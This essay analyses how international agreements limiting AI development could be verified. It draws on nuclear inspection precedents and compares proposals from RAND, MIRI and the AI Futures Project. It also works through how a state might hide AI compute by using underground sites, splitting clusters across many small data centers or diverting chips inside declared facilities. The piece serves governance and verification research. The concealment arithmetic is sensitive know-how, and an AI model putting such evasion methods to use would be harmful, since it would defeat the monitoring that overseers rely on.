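Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI development, mostly because they fear very advanced systems could cause a global catastrophe. An analyst who overestimates the size of a data center today can publish a correction, but under an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, the same mistake could lead to a false accusation of cheating. A missed site could let one side gain a dangerous lead.

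Inspectors would have three jobs: checking that declared sites match their owners' descriptions, finding undeclared sites, and establishing what the chips at known sites are computing. Public evidence is most useful for the first, because inspectors start with an address and a claim they can test. It can help with the second if the hidden site is large, but it is of very little use for the third.

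### Nuclear precedents

The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Until the early 1990s, its inspectors mostly visited sites governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had regularly visited.

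The IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that most countries have since adopted. It lets inspectors visit a location to resolve a question about a country's declaration. The question can come from a satellite image, a trade record or a scientific paper, so open-source evidence can lead to an inspection. The agency normally has to ask the government for an explanation first. The agency now routinely uses satellite images to check governments' statements and plan its visits, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

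The exposure of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows how open sources can contribute. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published commercial satellite images and concluded that the plant was probably for enriching uranium. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges there.

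The images corrected the exiles' description, but analysts knew where to look only because of the exiles, whose own sources were not public. Natanz also shows that a secret site is not necessarily a violation. Under the rules Iran then followed, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Outside analysts found China's new missile silos without a tip of that kind. In June 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute reported about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in the western desert. They had searched commercial satellite images for the temporary domes that China had put over silos at a known training site. Within two months, other researchers had found two more fields, bringing the total to about 300 silos. Some Chinese commentators said the sites were wind farms, but the US Defense Department later confirmed that they were silo fields. The images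 could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles.

A resemblance can also mislead. In November 2011, the Associated Press reported that the layout of a complex at Al-Hasakah, Syria, closely matched plans for an enrichment plant that a Pakistani smuggling network had supplied to Libya. Journalists and analysts soon traced the site's history as a cotton-spinning mill. The silo hunters had hundreds of examples of a distinctive sign, whereas the case for Al-Hasakah rested on the floor plan of one industrial building. A data center of ordinary size is more like the mill, because it has no comparably distinctive sign.

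### How AI chips differ from uranium

Uranium enrichment and AI chip production both depend on a few specialised plants. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Counting chips as they leave the factory is therefore easier than finding them afterwards.

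In other respects, compute is harder to control. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount does not change much over time. No such figure exists for AI, and developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. A compute limit that is safe one year could be too high a few years later.

Nuclear material also leaves physical traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and can find particles of enriched uranium years after the work stopped. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions, and its operator can erase its memory. The model itself is a file, so if the operator copies it elsewhere before inspectors arrive, closing the data center will not undo the violation.

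AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for decades. This difference favours inspectors, because a country that hid chips before an agreement began would have a shrinking share of the world's compute unless it kept acquiring new ones.

### The place of open sources in AI proposals

Wasil and colleagues, writing in 2024 before the more detailed proposals, gave public evidence a fairly large role. They listed ten verification methods and classed five as national technical means, which a state can use on its own to monitor others without their consent. These five were remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Open-source investigators also use versions of remote sensing and customs data, though a government can draw on classified satellites and unpublished customs files as well.

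For each method, Wasil and colleagues described a way to evade it. A country could hide a data center from satellites by building it underground and pumping its heat into a lake. It could avoid customs records by making its own chips, or defeat energy monitoring by putting the computers inside a power station. These evasions would work against open-source investigators too.

Later proposals rely more on access to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper whose authors include three researchers at the think tank RAND, sets out six "layers" of verification:

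- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In principle, each layer could detect violations on its own. The paper mentions satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements. This ranking makes sense because the purpose is to check how countries use thousands of chips over several months, which satellite images cannot show.

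The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task), gives another reason not to depend on satellites. A single hidden data center might be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared data center and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also check roughly where future chips were by timing their replies to servers in known places, as long as nobody extracted the secret key that identifies each chip.

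MIRI's researchers have also drafted an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs, restrict some research and move almost all AI chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips elsewhere, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft lists open-source intelligence among several ways to locate existing chips at the start, along with mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a country can demand at a site it finds suspicious.

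Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include satellite surveillance, among them a 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin School AI governance programme. Seven include a registry of chips' locations, and two have no method for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail as the permitted amount of compute falls. They also point out that if inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Open sources would then matter most in the first months, and records investigators had saved before the agreement could be more valuable than anything they collected later.

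### How much compute a country could hide

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would put AI chips in licensed data centers that each country's auditors could inspect. A supplement estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could secretly keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute.

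That range assumes that China begins competently diverting chips one year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States could still have strong suspicions. The range applies to the day the agreement starts, so it does not account for later discoveries.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median estimate, 1.5 million, is 0.75 percent of the total. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of chips. That would leave 1.5 percent hidden, about twice the median and close to the top of the range.

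Today, 1.5 million H100e is a lot of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the world has about 20 million H100e and that China has access to an eighth of that, or 2.5 million. If China still had an eighth of the much larger world total in 2029, it would have to hide about 6 percent of its compute to reach the median.

The scenario's estimate of how much compute China would hide depends heavily on how well the United States enforces the plan. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, which is 1.5 to 8 percent of a world total of 20 million. Almost any amount in that range is more than the share the scenario has China hiding. The two estimates measure different things, because smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden in China, where dealers can sell them openly. But existing export controls have apparently let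 through a larger share than the scenario allows for, so the scenario assumes that enforcement will improve a lot.

The AI Futures Project's members say they disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain. They expect a hidden project to progress slowly because it would have so little compute. In one branch of their scenario, it has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the total. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group thinks other countries would very likely discover a project of this size in that time, but is less sure of this.

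Critics doubt that the amount of compute is the right measure of danger. Discussing the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader argued that researchers could find a much more efficient way to train AI, making even modest hardware dangerous. Another replied that most improvements in training methods need large-scale compute, which would limit what a small project could do. If the first reader is right, an agreement could fail even with 99 percent of the chips accounted for. Open sources could not help much in finding a small project, because a few hundred chips leave hardly any public trace.

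The value of a hidden cluster also depends on how much other AI hardware exists. Plan A lets the countries keep building monitored data centers, so 100,000 hidden chips would soon be a tiny fraction of the total. If governments instead dismantled most AI hardware, the same 100,000 chips could give their owner a large advantage. But critics have also argued that a hidden cluster could be more valuable under Plan A, because someone with a secret, more capable AI could try to seize some of the plan's many data centers and robots.

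### One large site or many small ones

Epoch AI's figures for known data centers show what hiding 1.5 million H100e would involve. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger campus and 946 megawatts of IT power:

- 14 × 81,000 = about 1.13 million H100e
- 946 megawatts ÷ 1.13 million = 0.83 kilowatts per H100e
- 1.5 million × 0.83 kilowatts = about 1.25 gigawatts

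A single site of that size would be larger than Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Even underground, it would have to release more than a gigawatt of heat. Plan A considers a covert project beneath a hydroelectric dam, which would provide both electricity and cooling water, and concludes that the project would probably fail.

The obvious alternative is to divide the chips among many sites:

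| H100e per site | Number of sites | IT power per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1 | 1,250 MW |
| 11,900 | 126 | just under 10 MW |
| 5,000 | 300 | 4.2 MW |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.8 MW |
| 100 | 15,000 | 83 kW |
| 16 | 93,750 | 13 kW |

Sites in the second row are just below the size at which the one published test of automated satellite search found every data center. Each site in the fourth row would use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. The 15,000 sites in the fifth row would be hard to hide because there are so many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts worldwide, so a country would need roughly as many secret ones as now exist.

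Splitting a cluster makes each part harder to detect but gives investigators more sites to find. If each of 126 sites independently had a 1 percent chance of discovery, the probability that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.99¹²⁶, or about 28 percent. With 1,500 sites and a 0.1 percent chance at each, it would be about 22 percent. Finding one site may be enough to expose cheating on an agreement, though it would not reveal how many others there were. The chances of discovery are not independent in practice, because a shared supplier or design could lead investigators from one site to the next, and a method that could not detect sites of this size would miss them all.

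MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar argument about people. A secret network of very small sites would need tens of thousands of locations, technicians would have to visit each one, and the country could not be sure that none of the technicians would report it. This is a good argument against the networks in the last rows of the table, but a weaker one against a network of 126 sites, which a military organisation could staff with people it had already vetted.

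More efficient chips would make compute easier to hide. Chips three times as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would need only about 420 megawatts for the same 1.5 million H100e, or 42 sites of just under 10 megawatts each. If each site still had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, there would be a 66 percent chance that all of them stayed hidden. A country that had to use chips like those at Horinger would need 3.1 gigawatts, or about 315 sites. Export controls that limit a country to less efficient chips could therefore help inspectors as well as slow AI development.

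Distributed training makes a divided cluster useful. Each group of chips works alone for a while and then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, so the groups can be far apart. Training the language model Covenant-72B involved 20 groups, which exchanged updates once every 30 steps. Covenant-72B is small compared with leading models, and nobody has publicly shown that the method works well with hundreds of groups. The *Mechanisms* report nevertheless warns that, because of distributed training, inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

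A country might be able to do forbidden work without secret buildings by using a small fraction of the chips in a declared data center. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, and detecting the work would require devices or inspectors inside the data center.

### Which rules leave visible signs

Open sources are more useful for some rules than others:

| Rule | Public evidence of a violation | What it could miss |
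|---|---|---|
| No data center above a certain size | Cleared land, cooling equipment, substations, heat | A cluster divided among smaller sites |
| A limit on a country's AI chips | Sales, customs and court records, tenders | Mislabelled, rented or domestically made chips |
| No training run above a certain size | A large site that appears to be running | What the site was computing |
| No AI for a particular purpose | Tenders, vendor marketing, staff profiles | Any use that its operator keeps out of public documents |

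A cap on the size of data centers is the easiest term to check, since construction is visible for months before the chips arrive. This would give the verifier time to object before anyone had broken the rule. A cap stated in megawatts is easier to check than one in H100 equivalents, because images reveal power more reliably than the type of chip.

A ban on a particular use of AI is the hardest kind to check with overhead imagery, but documents can help. For instance, the Chinese army's requests for software to make deepfakes or control groups of aircraft were public. Such requests would be good evidence that an army wanted a forbidden system. But an agreement would probably make them rarer, because an army planning to break it would have a strong reason to stop publishing them.

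Limits on training are in between, and the number in the rule matters a great deal. They are usually stated in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An H100 working at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Dividing a limit by that figure gives the number of chips that could reach it in 100 days:

| Training limit | H100e needed | IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency |
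|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 120 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,200 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 120,000 | 100 MW |

Scher and colleagues propose the first limit. The other two come from proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator in a hurry would need a site that satellites could find, but at 10²⁴ FLOP it would need only a machine room.

A patient violator could use fewer chips, but with 1,200 H100e instead of 120,000, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10,000 days, or 27 years, and the result would be worthless by then. However, 16 H100e could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to monitor almost every group of chips larger than that. Their agreement would therefore depend on chip records and inspections, and satellite images would play little part once it was running.

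Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit that was too high could be disastrous. They consider a low limit safest, but it is also one of the hardest rules to check with public evidence. Governments that wanted to rely mainly on satellites would have to accept a higher limit and the extra risk.

Inspectors could check a training limit at a declared site by restricting how much data each rack can send and receive. A chatbot's answers are small, but racks that are training a model together have to exchange very large updates. At one byte per parameter, a single update to a trillion-parameter model would take almost 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. Compressing the updates could partly evade this restriction, but it would still be a much more direct test than anything an outsider could do.

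### Whether public evidence should trigger inspections

Suppose a newspaper publishes images of an unexplained building with rows of cooling units. The other parties to the agreement would then have to decide whether the images justify demanding entry.

One reason to let public evidence trigger an inspection is that waiting for certainty could mean inspectors arrive too late, after a violator has trained and copied a model. Countries without spy satellites can also use public evidence to raise a complaint, and anyone can check it. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with secret intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist, so other governments would have good reason to be wary of another accusation based on evidence they could not see.

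The main objection is that if hidden sites are rare, most suspicious buildings may be innocent. A rival could also forge evidence, or use a weak suspicion as an excuse to enter a military base. In 1998, US intelligence agencies, which had better images than any outsider, suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors visited in May 1999, after months of negotiation, and found the tunnels unfinished and mostly empty.

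Kumchang-ri can also be an argument for inspections. The visit resolved a dangerous suspicion, which neither side could have done with more photographs. An agreement can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to an awkward visit, but hardly any public evidence is strong enough to justify sanctions or an attack.

A sensible agreement would therefore require different amounts of evidence at different stages, as the IAEA's rules do. A published image could be enough to require a government to explain a building. An explanation that contradicted the building's power supply or purchase records could justify a visit, and penalties would require evidence that inspectors found inside. A government might refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993 when the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could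 treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation or as a violation itself.

Someone still has to decide whether an explanation is good enough. Existing treaties offer two opposite models. The Chemical Weapons Convention favours the accuser, because an inspection that one country demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Even so, no country demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, favours the accused, because an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of 51 council members.

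Voting would be more awkward for AI. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so the accused country would hold half of the votes. They partly avoid this problem by supporting each country's independent efforts to check on the other, but neither country can inspect the other's data centers on its own.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, says that Plan A has the same gap. The plan describes in detail how each country could see and even destroy the other's compute, but has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, the two presidents bargain and "yell at each other". The essay contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar gives a clear signal that missiles are in the air, and says that a panel of experts who disagree about whether an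 AI project is dangerous would be a much worse alarm. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that an agreement that handled disputes case by case would still be better than none.

The objection is even stronger for open-source evidence, which is often ambiguous about the facts in dispute. A quota of inspections would reduce the problem. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases, without a vote on each one. An AI agreement could extend the quota to suspicious buildings. With 20 visits a year and leads that are right one time in ten, a country could expect to find two hidden sites a year. It would not have to persuade anyone that a lead was good, and the limit would discourage it from wasting visits on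 bad ones.

These designs matter only if governments want an agreement. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives its scenario only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. It also estimates a risk of about 48 percent that the plan, if adopted, would fail or be badly weakened in its first decade. Friedman argues that a plan cannot test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. The criticism is fair, although better verification could make governments somewhat more willing to sign.

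### Whether publicity teaches concealment

When investigators publish how they found a site, they show the owners of other sites what to hide. Chinese officials probably deleted surveillance tenders after journalists wrote about them, and camera companies removed pages within days of a reporter's questions. After Natanz was exposed, Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Western leaders revealed the plant in 2009. Iran may have chosen the mountain more out of fear of air strikes than fear of satellites.

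Secrecy also has drawbacks. When investigators keep their methods to themselves, outsiders cannot find their mistakes, and a government can dismiss the result as an invention. The articles that identified Al-Hasakah as a spinning mill were possible only because the original claim was public. Publicity may deter cheating by showing how much outsiders can see, though it could equally reassure a government whose site nobody has mentioned.

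Whether to publish a finding or give it to inspectors first depends on how easily the other side can remove the evidence. Officials can quickly delete a tender, so an investigator who finds one may have good reason to give it to inspectors before publishing it. Publishing satellite images of cooling towers is less risky, because officials can't remove the towers quickly and a country that already expects satellites overhead learns little from another article about them. Heat and power use are the least sensitive evidence to publish, since any government planning a hidden data center will know that both can reveal it.

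An agreement could also limit concealment. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI, as well as data exchanges. Countries could go further and agree to publish permits and grid connections for all large industrial sites. Inspectors would then have more documents to compare with satellite images, and an unexplained gap in the records would be more suspicious than it is today.
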